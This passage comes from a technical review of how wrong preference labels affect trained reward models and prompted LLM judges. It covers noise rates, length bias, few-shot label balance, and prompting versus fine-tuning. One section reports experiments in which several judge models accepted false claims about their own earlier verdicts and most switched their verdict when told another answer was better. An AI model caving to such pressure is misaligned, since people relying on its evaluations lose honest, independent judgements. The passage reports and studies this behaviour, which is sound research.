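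Accuracy changed much less. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30% and 17.4 points with 50%, where the model was guessing. These figures imply that accuracy on the original data was about 67%. Because HH-RLHF's test labels contain errors too, they understate the loss of clean accuracy. If 24.5% of the test labels are wrong, as the agreement rate for HH-RLHF suggests, and those errors are unrelated to the model's, then

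measured accuracy = 0.245 + 0.51 × clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy would then have fallen from about 84% to 75% with 30% of labels swapped, which is twice the measured drop.

A small change in accuracy can also hide many changed verdicts. With 10% of labels swapped, the reward model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have changed from matching the test label to contradicting it, while 5.2% changed the other way. Some of these verdicts might have changed even if Wu had retrained the model on the original labels. With 30% swapped, 20.4% of verdicts differed.

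Swapped labels also made the scores depend more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 at a 10% swap rate and 0.29 at 30%. At 50%, where the labels contained no information about quality or length, the correlation fell to 0.15, but the scores were so compressed that this figure is hard to interpret. The rank correlation at 50% was 0.39. Annotators' preferences could not have produced it, so it must come from the starting model or the training process. A company therefore can't assume that random label errors will make the reward model's mistakes random too.

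Statistical tests can detect these changes if the company also has a reward model trained on clean labels. A test that compared the two models pair by pair detected 10% corruption in 64% of trials and 20% corruption in every trial. But a company with clean labels would have little reason to train on the corrupted ones.

The same problem appeared earlier in robotics. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on several kinds of imperfect preferences, including a set with 10% of labels flipped. Test accuracy stayed high, but robots trained with the learned rewards did much worse. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. The difference between a reward model's accuracy and the behaviour it produces can matter for language models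 as well. When Wu used the reward model trained with 50% of labels swapped to pick the best of several answers, it did no better than random selection.

### When labels also record the strength of a preference

Some datasets record how much better one answer is, which makes other kinds of error possible. Afsharrad and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on labels from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (it is much better). The boundaries between these seven levels are parameters of their loss function, learned during training. They tested the model on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two public collections of answer pairs with known verdicts.

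In one test, labels were moved up or down by one level. When every label was moved, average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. But a one-level move can only turn a slight preference for A into a tie or a stronger preference for A, never into a preference for B. The test therefore shows that the model's accuracy holds up when annotators misjudge the strength of a preference, but it provides little evidence about what happens when they choose the wrong answer.

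A harder test replaced some labels with one of the seven levels, chosen at random. If the original label favoured A, the replacement favours B three times out of seven, so replacing 25% of labels reverses about 11% of preferences.

| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
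| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

At 25%, accuracy matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe the result as matching the baseline. The decline is fairly steady up to 75% and then steep, because at 100% the labels contain no information about the answers.

Small differences in these results may not mean much. In the test that shifted labels by one level, accuracy on RewardBench was lower with 75% of labels changed (80.8%) than with all of them changed (84.6%), which suggests that results vary by a few points between runs. The noise tests didn't include an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, so they can't show whether the new loss function made the model more robust to label errors.

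### Errors that more data does not correct

All these experiments with random errors depend on mistakes being unrelated to the content of the answers. When the error rate varies between pairs, the formula applies to each pair x separately:

q(x) = (1 − 2η(x))p(x) + η(x).

The reward margin on a pair keeps its sign only if η(x), the probability that the pair is mislabeled, is below one half. A low average error rate doesn't guarantee this for every pair. On pairs that annotators usually mislabel, collecting more of their labels makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

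Suppose the longer of two support answers is better in 70% of pairs and the shorter in the other 30%. The company's annotators mistake length for effort, so they mislabel only 3% of pairs when the longer answer is better but 60% when the shorter one is, an average error rate of about 20%. If every pair has one clearly better answer, a reward model can match these error rates exactly by adding 1.54 to the better answer's reward and 1.94 to the longer answer's.

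That model always prefers the longer answer, so its clean accuracy is 70%. A model trained on unlimited data with symmetric noise at the same error rate would reach 100%. The margins wouldn't reveal the problem, because the annotators' consistent errors make the model look confident. When the longer answer is better, its margin is 3.48, far above the limit of 1.39 for symmetric noise.

A reward model can learn a harmful preference for length even if most labels are correct on both kinds of pair. Suppose annotators are wrong on 40% of the pairs in which the shorter answer is better, instead of 60%. The average error rate falls to 14%, and the advantages become 1.94 for quality and 1.54 for length. The model now ranks the training pairs correctly. But if a new short answer has only half the quality lead over its longer rival, its advantage in quality is 0.97, which is less than the rival's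 1.54 advantage in length, so the model prefers the worse answer.

Errors that are merely more common on close comparisons are less harmful in theory if they follow the Bradley–Terry pattern. They shrink all margins by the same factor and leave the ranking intact if there are enough labels. With limited data, they still do harm. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) simulated annotators who make such errors at rates from 5% to 38% in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, an earlier version of their 2025 paper. They trained small reward models on 40,000 labels at each rate and used them to pick the best of 500 answers.

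The answers the reward models selected generally got worse as the error rate rose. Bradley–Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. At higher rates, quality fell less with classifiers that predicted whether each answer would win without comparing it directly with its rival. Error rates in real preference data are often above 10%, so the Bradley–Terry models' advantage may not carry over to real data.

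Real label errors that depend on the text can do more harm than simulated ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study in which BERT was robust to artificial label noise but lost substantial accuracy with realistic, text-dependent errors. An experiment that swaps labels at random may therefore underestimate how much real annotators' errors will harm a reward model.

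Errors on close comparisons are also hard to find and remove. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculate how well someone who knew the true scores could tell from a single label whether it had been flipped. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or correct, the lowest possible error rate is 1 / (1 + e^|Δ|), where Δ is the true difference in score. That rate is 27% when Δ is 1 and 0.7% when Δ is 5. Filtering can therefore catch many mistakes on clear pairs, but on close pairs it will miss some wrong labels or discard correct ones.

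Wu tested whether errors on close pairs also do more damage. He swapped the labels of either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Swapping the closest pairs nearly eliminated the score gap between chosen and rejected answers for both starting models, while swapping the clearest pairs left most of it intact. DeBERTa's verdicts differed from the clean model's on 40% of test pairs after the close swaps and 23% after the clear ones.

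That result is surprising because wrong labels on clear pairs should do more harm. If the true differences in score follow a normal distribution, the closest 30% of pairs account for about 7% of the total difference and the clearest 30% for 58%, so reversing the clear pairs should remove much more of the information about quality. Wu argues that close pairs provide a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns, but he doesn't explain how he calculated the margins he used to choose the pairs. Without that detail, it is hard to say why the experiment contradicts the calculation above.

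The experiment also put more errors in the selected group than ordinary annotation would. Wu swapped every label in the group, whereas annotators who guessed on close pairs would get about half right. Only a strong shared bias, such as always choosing the longer of two similar answers, could make nearly all the labels in such a group wrong.

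## What do wrong examples do to a prompted judge?

A few random errors among the examples usually reduce a prompted judge's accuracy only slightly, because the judge already has a standard of quality and uses the examples partly to recognise the task. Errors do more harm when they skew the examples towards one verdict, when a mislabelled example closely resembles the item being judged, or when a long prompt repeats the same mistake many times. Much of the evidence comes from models that classify text or answer questions, so applying it to judges involves some inference.

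### Four ways an example affects a verdict

Suppose an annotator had mislabelled Example 4 in the support prompt, preferring the apology to the instructions for cancelling a plan.

Even with the wrong label, the example shows the judge that its task is to compare two support answers and reply with a letter. The task doesn't depend on which letter is correct, so the wrong label does no harm here.

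The error changes the four labels from A, B, B, A to A, B, B, B, which can make "B" a more likely next token regardless of what the new answers contain. For a pairwise judge, this favours the second answer, and randomising the order of the answers spreads this bias evenly over good and bad ones. Randomising does not help a judge that accepts or rejects answers one at a time. If most of its examples end in "accept", it can become more lenient towards every answer.

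The judge may also copy the verdict of the most similar example. The refund question resembles the cancellation question because in both, Answer A gives steps and Answer B apologises. A wrong label on the cancellation question is therefore more likely to mislead the judge on the refund question than a wrong label on the invoice question.

Finally, the judge can learn a new rule from the labels taken together. One label in favour of an apology is weak evidence that this company values apologies above instructions, but fifty would be strong evidence. Errors have this effect only if they follow a pattern, which scattered misclicks do not.

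### How often a prompt contains wrong labels

If a company draws four examples for a prompt at random from a pool of labels, the pool's error rate determines how many wrong labels the prompt is likely to contain.

| Wrong labels among four | 10% of pool wrong | 20% of pool wrong | 30% of pool wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 41% | 24% |
| One | 29% | 41% | 41% |
| Two or more | 5% | 18% | 35% |

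If 20% of labels are wrong, 41% of randomly drawn four-example prompts contain no error and 18% have at least half their labels wrong. A company that uses one prompt for 100,000 verdicts draws its examples only once, so judging more answers won't average out the errors.

The share of wrong labels varies less from prompt to prompt when each prompt contains more examples. With 16 examples at the same error rate, only 3% of prompts contain no errors, and fewer than 1% have at least half their labels wrong.

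Errors also upset the balance of verdicts. Suppose a prompt should contain two acceptances and two rejections. If symmetric noise flips 20% of labels, there is a 24% chance that at least three of the four are labeled acceptances and the same chance that at least three are labeled rejections. If annotators instead never reject a good answer but accept 40% of bad ones, the average error rate is still 20%, but the chance of at least three acceptances rises to 64%, and a majority of rejections is impossible.

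### Why a strong standard resists a few errors

A simple Bayesian model shows how a prior standard and a few labels might combine. Language models don't necessarily make this calculation, and the numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose the judge considers two possible standards. Under the quality standard, the more useful answer wins, and under the length standard, the longer one does. The judge starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of quality and assumes that 20% of labels are wrong. If the shorter answer is more useful, a label in its favour has a probability of 0.8 under the quality standard and 0.2 under the length standard, so it multiplies the odds by 4. A label for the longer answer divides them by 4. When the more useful answer is also the longer one, the label doesn't help to tell the standards apart. After c labels that favour quality over length and w labels that favour length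 over quality,

odds in favour of quality = 99 × 4^(c − w).

If the prompt contains three labels that favor length and none that favor quality, the odds are still about 1.5 to 1 for quality, so the judge keeps using the quality standard. It switches to length only if the labels favoring length outnumber those favoring quality by at least four.

The next table compares symmetric noise with the length-biased annotators described earlier, who mislabel 60% of the pairs where the shorter answer is better. The average error rate is about 20% in both cases.

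| Examples in the prompt | Length standard wins, symmetric noise | Length standard wins, length-biased annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | under 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 87% |

The judge's prior carries the same weight however long the prompt is, but the labels' combined weight grows with each example. Under symmetric noise, most of the labels that distinguish quality from length favour quality, so adding examples reinforces the prior and makes the judge more resistant to random errors. With length-biased annotators, most of those labels favour length, so adding examples makes the judge less resistant to the bias, and enough of them will outweigh any prior.

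A weaker prior protects the judge less. If the judge started with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of quality, two more labels for length than for quality would be enough to overcome that prior, and length-biased annotators would produce that margin in 12% of four-example prompts.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) uses a similar Bayesian framework to explain why large language models adapt quickly when a prompt reverses the usual meaning of labels. But the two-standard model leaves out copying, because it gives every informative example the same weight, no matter how closely the example resembles the item to judge. It also leaves open how much weight real models give to labels, which researchers have disputed since 2022.

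### The dispute over labels in prompts

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported that correct labels on a prompt's examples hardly mattered. They tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt contained 16 examples with either correct labels or random ones, which are wrong half the time on a two-way task. Random labels lowered performance by 0–5 points in nearly all cases, an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

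The researchers then replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, which lowered performance by 3–16 points in most of the set-ups they tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5–16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples had evidently helped by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible. An example with a wrong label still shows both, as long as the label is one of the possible answers.

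Some of the models had little accuracy to lose. Min and colleagues note that three of them, when predicting labels directly, were not significantly better than guessing on many of the datasets. In a separate test, GPT-J, one of the three, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) challenged the conclusion by looking at datasets individually. The researchers varied the share of correct labels and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy. Across 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, so a 20% error rate would lower it by about 6 points. The slope was slightly negative on some datasets and as high as 0.815 on one for detecting hate speech, where a 20% error rate would lower accuracy by about 16 points. On most datasets with slopes below 0.1,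 the models performed poorly even with correct labels.

The two papers reached different results partly because they measured different things. The results that Min and colleagues emphasise often come from a method that scores each label by how probable the input text is given that label, rather than how probable the label is given the text. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* found that this method was less sensitive to wrong labels. The choice of datasets and accuracy measure also affected the size of the drop.

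Some of the sensitivity came from the balance of labels. Most posts in a hate-speech dataset are harmless, so flipping labels at random makes "hate" much more common among the examples. When the researchers balanced the examples on several such datasets, the average slope was 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J. At those slopes, a 20% error rate would still lower performance by about 4 and 6 points, respectively.

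Sensitivity to wrong labels rose as the number of examples increased from 1 to 16, and fell when the prompt described the task in more detail. A judge with a full written rubric and four examples should therefore depend less on its labels than one that has to infer the standard from 16 examples.

### Whether larger models follow wrong labels more

Wrong examples can mislead a larger model more than a smaller one, even though the larger model has stronger prior knowledge. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the prompt, so that, for example, positive reviews were marked "negative". Small models kept to the labels' usual meaning, while large models followed the examples. The pattern appeared across several model families, including GPT-3 and PaLM.

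The larger models were also better at learning arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar", which give no clue to the task. In terms of the Bayesian model, they seem to have a stronger prior and also to give each example more weight. Training a model to follow instructions strengthened both its use of prior knowledge and its ability to learn from examples, but it strengthened the use of prior knowledge more. Since most judges have had this training, they may be less swayed by reversed labels than models of the same size without it.

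*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested two families of open models, LLaMA and Falcon, with 100 random sets of examples per task. Accuracy was usually significantly worse with reversed labels.

A prompt with reversed labels is an extreme case because the labels consistently fit the opposite rule. A model that follows them is learning correctly from its examples, but its sensitivity to them makes its judgments worse. When 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the same sensitivity should help the model find the rule behind the other 80%.

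### Moderate error rates and copied answers

*In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested label error rates from 0% to 50% on three tasks: recognising paraphrases, rating film reviews on a five-point scale and detecting hateful tweets. For each test item, software retrieved ten labelled examples. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the three tasks, when the software chose the examples most similar to the item.

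| Wrong labels | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.2% | 63.8% | 64.9% |
| 10% | 54.1% | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 51.4% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| 30% | 50.9% | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| 40% | 45.1% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| 50% | 43.1% | 52.1% | 53.0% |

At a 20% error rate, the two larger models lost about 2 and 4 points, and the smallest lost nearly 6. All three lost more between 30% and 40% than in any other step. Sampling may explain part of that larger drop, because the chance that at least five of ten labels are wrong rises from 3% at an error rate of 20% to 15% at 30% and 37% at 40%.

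These averages would hide much of the risk for a judge with a fixed prompt. Each test item had its own ten examples, so an unlucky draw affected only that item. When Kang and colleagues redrew the errors ten times, the standard deviation of Llama-2's accuracy was only about 1 point. A judge that uses the same four examples for every verdict can't average over draws, so its accuracy should vary more between prompts.

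Retrieving similar examples has its own risk, because the model is most likely to copy wrong labels from those examples. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which Llama-2 was asked about the smallest units of living things, after a similar example that asked for the smallest unit of an organ. Llama-2 answered "Cells" when the example's answer was "Cells", but "Earth" when the researchers changed the example's answer to "Earth", even though the passage in its prompt stated that the cell is the basic unit of life.

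They measured the effect on six tasks that require written answers. In one of them, GeoQuery, the model turns questions about geography into database queries. The wrong answers in this test were irrelevant, like "Earth" in the example above.

| Wrong answers | Score with random examples | Score with similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.0 | 44.2 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 27.3 |
| 40% | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| 60% | 14.1 | 10.0 |

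Similar examples raised the score by 16 points when their answers were correct. That advantage disappeared at a 40% error rate, and at 60% similar examples did worse than random ones. Plausible mistakes did much less damage on this task. When 20% of the answers were plausible mistakes, the score with similar examples was still 41.3.

Across the six tasks, prompts with eight examples generally did worse than prompts with two when some of the example answers were wrong. That fits the copying explanation better than the Bayesian model, in which random errors should cancel out as the prompt grows.

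Classification was more robust to wrong labels. In a further test on two classification tasks, Gao, Zhang and colleagues found that wrong labels barely affected accuracy when the examples were chosen at random, but did substantial harm when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the new input. A judge that replies with one letter is closer to a classifier, while one that first writes an explanation also generates text and can copy faulty reasoning from its examples. A company that gives its judge similar past cases as examples for each new support answer should expect more harm from wrong labels than one that uses a fixed, varied set.

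*Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) measured copying more directly in models trained to translate. The researchers put a paraphrase of the test sentence into the prompt, then shuffled the translations so that none matched its source. A model that used similarity would repeat the translation attached to the paraphrase, while a model that copied blindly could repeat any of the others. Models that had seen only similar examples in training copied blindly more often than models that had also seen random ones. These models were specially trained, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary judge copies.

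### Reasoning models and long prompts

*From Harm to Help* (2025) found that models that reason step by step can copy an example's steps, and even its conclusion, when they don't fit the new problem. In one case, a correct example showed how to use the digits 1–8 to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, by splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new problem used the same digits but asked for a number divisible by 22. Misled by the similarity, the model again split the digits into two groups that each add up to 18, ignoring what divisibility by 22 requires.

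In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the text of prompt examples for sentiment classification, logical reasoning and maths problems, and gave each altered text its correct answer. Accuracy could still drop substantially, especially with smaller models, harder tasks and more altered examples. A prompt without label errors can therefore be worse than one with no examples, so an experiment on wrong labels needs a zero-shot baseline as well as a clean prompt.

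Wrong worked examples do more harm in large numbers. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) gave models examples in which both the reasoning and the answer were false. On a set of school maths problems and a task about dates, accuracy fell as the number of false examples grew, and had halved at 40. Earlier studies, by contrast, had concluded that faulty reasoning makes little difference. The false examples all showed bad reasoning, so they resemble a consistent error more than a 20% error rate.

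A model with no prior standard has to rely on the examples. A long prompt can then average out random errors, but in one study the benefit depended on the kind of error. *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested small models trained from scratch on linear regression. Each prompt contained up to 100 examples of an unknown formula with 20 coefficients. With ordinary random noise in the answers, predictions improved rapidly once there were more than 20 examples. The models performed poorly when the noise grew with the size of the answer or when there were occasional large errors.

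In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate answers to school maths problems from 1 to 10, with up to 512 rated examples in its prompt. With more examples, two runs of the judge gave the same rating more often, but this improvement stopped by 256 examples. Adding questions and answers without ratings made almost no difference, so the gain came from the ratings and the explanations attached to them.

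A judge can be consistent without being accurate, however. A model wrote the example ratings, and Song and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to decide whether the evaluations had improved. If the example ratings were too high for long solutions, a judge given 512 of them might consistently repeat that mistake. The experiment also didn't add wrong ratings, so it can't show how many errors a long judge prompt can contain before the judgments get worse.

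### When most examples say "yes"

Ahmad and colleagues tested how label balance affects a judge. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared answers to questions about videos with reference answers and replied "Yes" or "No". The researchers took 200 questions from each of two tests, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, kept the answers the same, and changed the four examples in the judge's prompt. One set of examples had one "Yes" label and three "No" labels, two sets had two of each, and one had three "Yes" labels and one "No".

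Two people also judged every answer, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and another language model settled their disagreements. The acceptance rate under this human consensus was 56.5% on NExT-QA and 63.5% on MSVD-QA.

| Test and example labels | Judge accepted | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Agreement with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA, 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% |
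| NExT-QA, 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% |
| NExT-QA, 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% |
| NExT-QA, 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% |
| MSVD-QA, 1 Yes, 3 No | 64.0% | 31 | 30 | 69.5% |
| MSVD-QA, 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 61.5% | 35 | 39 | 63.0% |
| MSVD-QA, 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 66.0% | 32 | 27 | 70.5% |
| MSVD-QA, 3 Yes, 1 No | 83.0% | 52 | 13 | 67.5% |

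With three "Yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. With three "No" examples, the rate stayed within 1.5 points of the consensus on both tests.

Agreement with the consensus would not have revealed the problem. On both tests, the judge agreed with the consensus more often with the set containing three "Yes" examples than with one of the balanced sets. But its errors had shifted toward accepting answers. It accepted 66 of the 87 NExT-QA answers that the consensus rejected, compared with 33 to 40 with the other sets. A company that uses the acceptance rate to measure its chatbot's progress would see a large improvement after switching to this set, even though the answers were the same.

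This experiment varied the balance of labels but kept them all correct, so it is only indirectly relevant to label errors. In a balanced set of four examples, mislabelling one rejection as an acceptance produces the same three-to-one balance. Annotators who approve bad answers could therefore make a judge too lenient, even if it learns nothing else from their mistakes. Wrong labels might also affect the judge in other ways, which this design can't measure.

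The evidence for this asymmetry is thin, because only one set of examples had three "Yes" labels, and the researchers used that same set on both tests. That set also had two questions about the order of events and one about causes, whereas the other sets had one about order and two about causes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this difference can't explain the result, because measured accuracy differed by only about 9 points between kinds of question. That makes the question mix a less likely explanation, but something peculiar to those four examples could still explain the result.

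When the prompt contained only one example, a "Yes" example led to an average acceptance rate 5 points higher than a "No" example on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA. But there were only two sets of each kind, the results for the two kinds overlapped on NExT-QA, and the answers may have changed along with the examples.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so "Yes" examples add to this bias, while "No" examples first have to cancel it. The results with balanced examples give this explanation little support, because the judge accepted fewer answers than the consensus in three of the four cases. The researchers didn't record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which could have shown whether the judge was close to accepting many of the answers it rejected. Until someone repeats the test with more sets and other judges, a company should watch for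 shifts in both directions and check the balance of its examples.

### False labels on the item being judged

A prompt can also contain a false statement about the item the judge is evaluating. Wu tested this with fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model compared 200 pairs of chatbot responses and explained its choices. In the next message, Wu falsely told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to say more about why. The experiment resembles Wu's test of swapped choices on people, except that the models could still see what they had written.

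Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. When Wu had the models give only their choice in the first reply, with no explanation, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six of the fifteen almost always corrected the mistake, whether or not they had given an explanation. Some judges therefore seem to rely on writing out their reasons to detect a false label, while others don't need to.

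Disagreement had a much stronger effect than a false report. In another condition, the message correctly stated the model's choice but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The thirteen models with valid results switched to the other response at a median rate of 91.4%. A judge asked to check an annotator's opinion may therefore simply agree with it.

Wu also reports that models were more likely to accept a false statement when their preference was weak. But he counted a preference as weak if it contradicted the dataset's human label, and did not measure the model's confidence. So judges accepted false statements more often when they had disagreed with the annotators. Many of those pairs may have been close in quality, and in others the judge may have changed a wrong answer to a right one.

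In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) changed the label shown to the judges but kept the evidence the same. The judges evaluated software that decides whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. One pair was the film *The Fast and the Furious* and the film series of the same name. The judge saw the software's decision, "match" or "non-match", and scored from 0 to 10 how well the evidence supported it.

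Reversing the decision moved the score by more than 2 points in 53–99% of pairs. With the more detailed of two prompts, the effect was larger for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o-mini, and largest for Claude Opus 4.7, in every comparison. On one dataset, the score moved that much in 64% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 71% for GPT-4o and 99% for Claude Opus 4.7.

A large shift can be correct, because the judge's task was to rate the displayed decision. If the software's decision is correctly "non-match" and the researchers change it to "match", a good judge should lower its score. The stronger judges' scores may have shifted more because these judges were better at recognising which decision was wrong. Their scores also agreed more closely with human scores on a separate set of 102 pairs, with a correlation of 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.86 for GPT-4o-mini.

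The direction of the shifts helps distinguish the two explanations. A judge that follows the evidence should move towards the displayed label in at most about half of the pairs. With the detailed prompt, twelve of the fifteen comparisons met that limit, with 50% or fewer of the scores moving towards the label. The clearest exception was Claude Opus 4.7 on databases whose entries had nearly identical names, where 65% did. Ravideshik and Kejriwal therefore describe the link between capability and sensitivity as an observed pattern and don't conclude that stronger judges are more biased.

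## Which holds up better on the same noisy labels?

No published experiment appears to settle this question. The closest one used text classification instead of preferences. Two small models lost less performance when noisy labels were in their prompts than when they were trained on the same labels, but the largest model showed no clear difference. The small models may have lost less with prompting only because they had learned little from the labels in the first place.

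### What a fair comparison holds constant

To compare a prompted judge with a trained reward model, the support company should build both from the same language model. Otherwise, one may do better only because its language model was better. Both should learn from the same pool of labels, with the same rate and type of error. The company should then test both on pairs with correct labels, and repeat the test with new draws of examples for the prompt, because one draw may happen to work unusually well.

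Anyone comparing the two also has to choose how many labels each evaluator gets. If both get the same four labels, the reward model has almost nothing to learn from. If the judge gets four and the reward model gets 10,000, the comparison is closer to real use, but any difference may come from the number of labels rather than how each evaluator handles errors. A thorough experiment would test both arrangements at several error rates and include a zero-shot judge.

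A brief search of arXiv found no experiment that compares prompted judges and trained reward models on the same preference labels while varying the error rate, though one may exist elsewhere. The available evidence comes from other tasks, or from comparisons that kept the error rate fixed.

### The closest match, with 16 labels each

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, compared putting 16 labelled examples in a model's prompt with fine-tuning the same model on those examples, which means training it further so that its weights change. They tested three models, from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic. They ran every test five times at each error rate.

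The table shows the average scores. The measure is macro-F1, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

| Wrong labels | GPT2-Large, prompted | GPT2-Large, fine-tuned | GPT2-XL, prompted | GPT2-XL, fine-tuned | GPT-J, prompted | GPT-J, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.9 | 47.1 | 40.0 | 45.6 | 47.3 | 44.8 |
| 25% | 36.4 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 39.1 | 42.0 | 41.2 |
| 50% | 32.0 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 35.6 | 36.3 | 36.8 |
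| 75% | 29.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 33.0 | 30.9 | 30.5 |
| 100% | 29.4 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 28.0 | 29.4 | 25.4 |

Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each set of scores and concluded that prompting was less sensitive to wrong labels in all three models. The difference is large for the two smaller models, where each extra percentage point of wrong labels lowered scores by about 0.09 points with prompting and 0.17 with fine-tuning.

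For GPT-J, the largest model, the slopes were almost equal, at 0.19 for prompting and 0.20 for fine-tuning. Without the last row, where every label is wrong, the order would reverse, with slopes of 0.22 for prompting and 0.19 for fine-tuning. With 25% of labels wrong, the tested rate closest to real preference data, GPT-J's score fell by 5.3 points with prompting and 3.6 with fine-tuning. The standard deviations of these scores were 9 to 13 points, so the GPT-J results show no clear difference between the methods.

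The smaller models' results are also less impressive than they look. On the three tasks with more than two categories, GPT2-Large scored 21.9 with clean labels in its prompt, roughly the score from random guessing, and 17.7 when every label was wrong. With fine-tuning, its score fell from 42.6 to 13.8, a larger drop because the model had learned more from the clean labels. On the two-category tasks, where guessing would score about 50, no model scored above 54 with either method, even with clean labels.

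Sixteen labels also leave little room for correct ones to outweigh wrong ones on similar answers, which is a reward model's main protection.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues kept every label correct but made one category much more common among the examples. On two-category tasks, when 15 of the 16 examples came from the same category, fine-tuned GPT-J's score fell from 52.4 to 34.3, about the score of a model that always gives the common answer. Prompted GPT-J's score barely changed. The video-question judge described earlier, by contrast, became more lenient when most of its examples said "yes". A reward model trained on pairs avoids this problem because every pair has one chosen and one rejected answer.

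### Labels from a weaker model

Two other studies used error-prone labels from a small model to teach a larger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from OpenAI, compared prompts containing five such weak labels with fine-tuning on weak labels, across seven language tasks. Prompting did poorly with smaller models but matched or beat fine-tuning with the largest ones. Adding a loss term that strengthened the model's confidence in its own predictions generally made fine-tuning better than prompting again.

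The researchers suspected that their tasks favoured prompting because similar questions might have been in the models' original training data. A company's own standard for support answers is less likely to have appeared there.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also used preference data, from ChatGPT, but only to train reward models. The researchers took the gap between a weak teacher's accuracy and the accuracy a strong model would have reached with the original labels, and measured how much of it the strong model closed when trained on the teacher's labels. If the teacher scores 65% and the strong model would score 75% with the original labels, a score of 66% closes a tenth of the gap. The reward models usually closed only about a tenth, much less than models on the other language tasks, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Results from ordinary classification may therefore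 overstate how well fine-tuning would do on preferences.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compared the two methods on Llama-3 8B at a range of budgets. The weak labels came from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5. The paper set hypothetical prices of 10 cents for a weak label and one dollar for a high-quality one. The table shows the best accuracy each method reached within each budget, averaged over three binary tasks about common sense and reading.

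| Budget | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Weak labels in the best fine-tuning mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 58% | no result | – |
| $17 | 58% | 60% | all |
| $65 | 58% | 70% | all |
| $257 | 58% | 77% | about 90% |
| $1,025 | 58% | 82% | about 30% |
| $4,097 | 58% | 87% | none |

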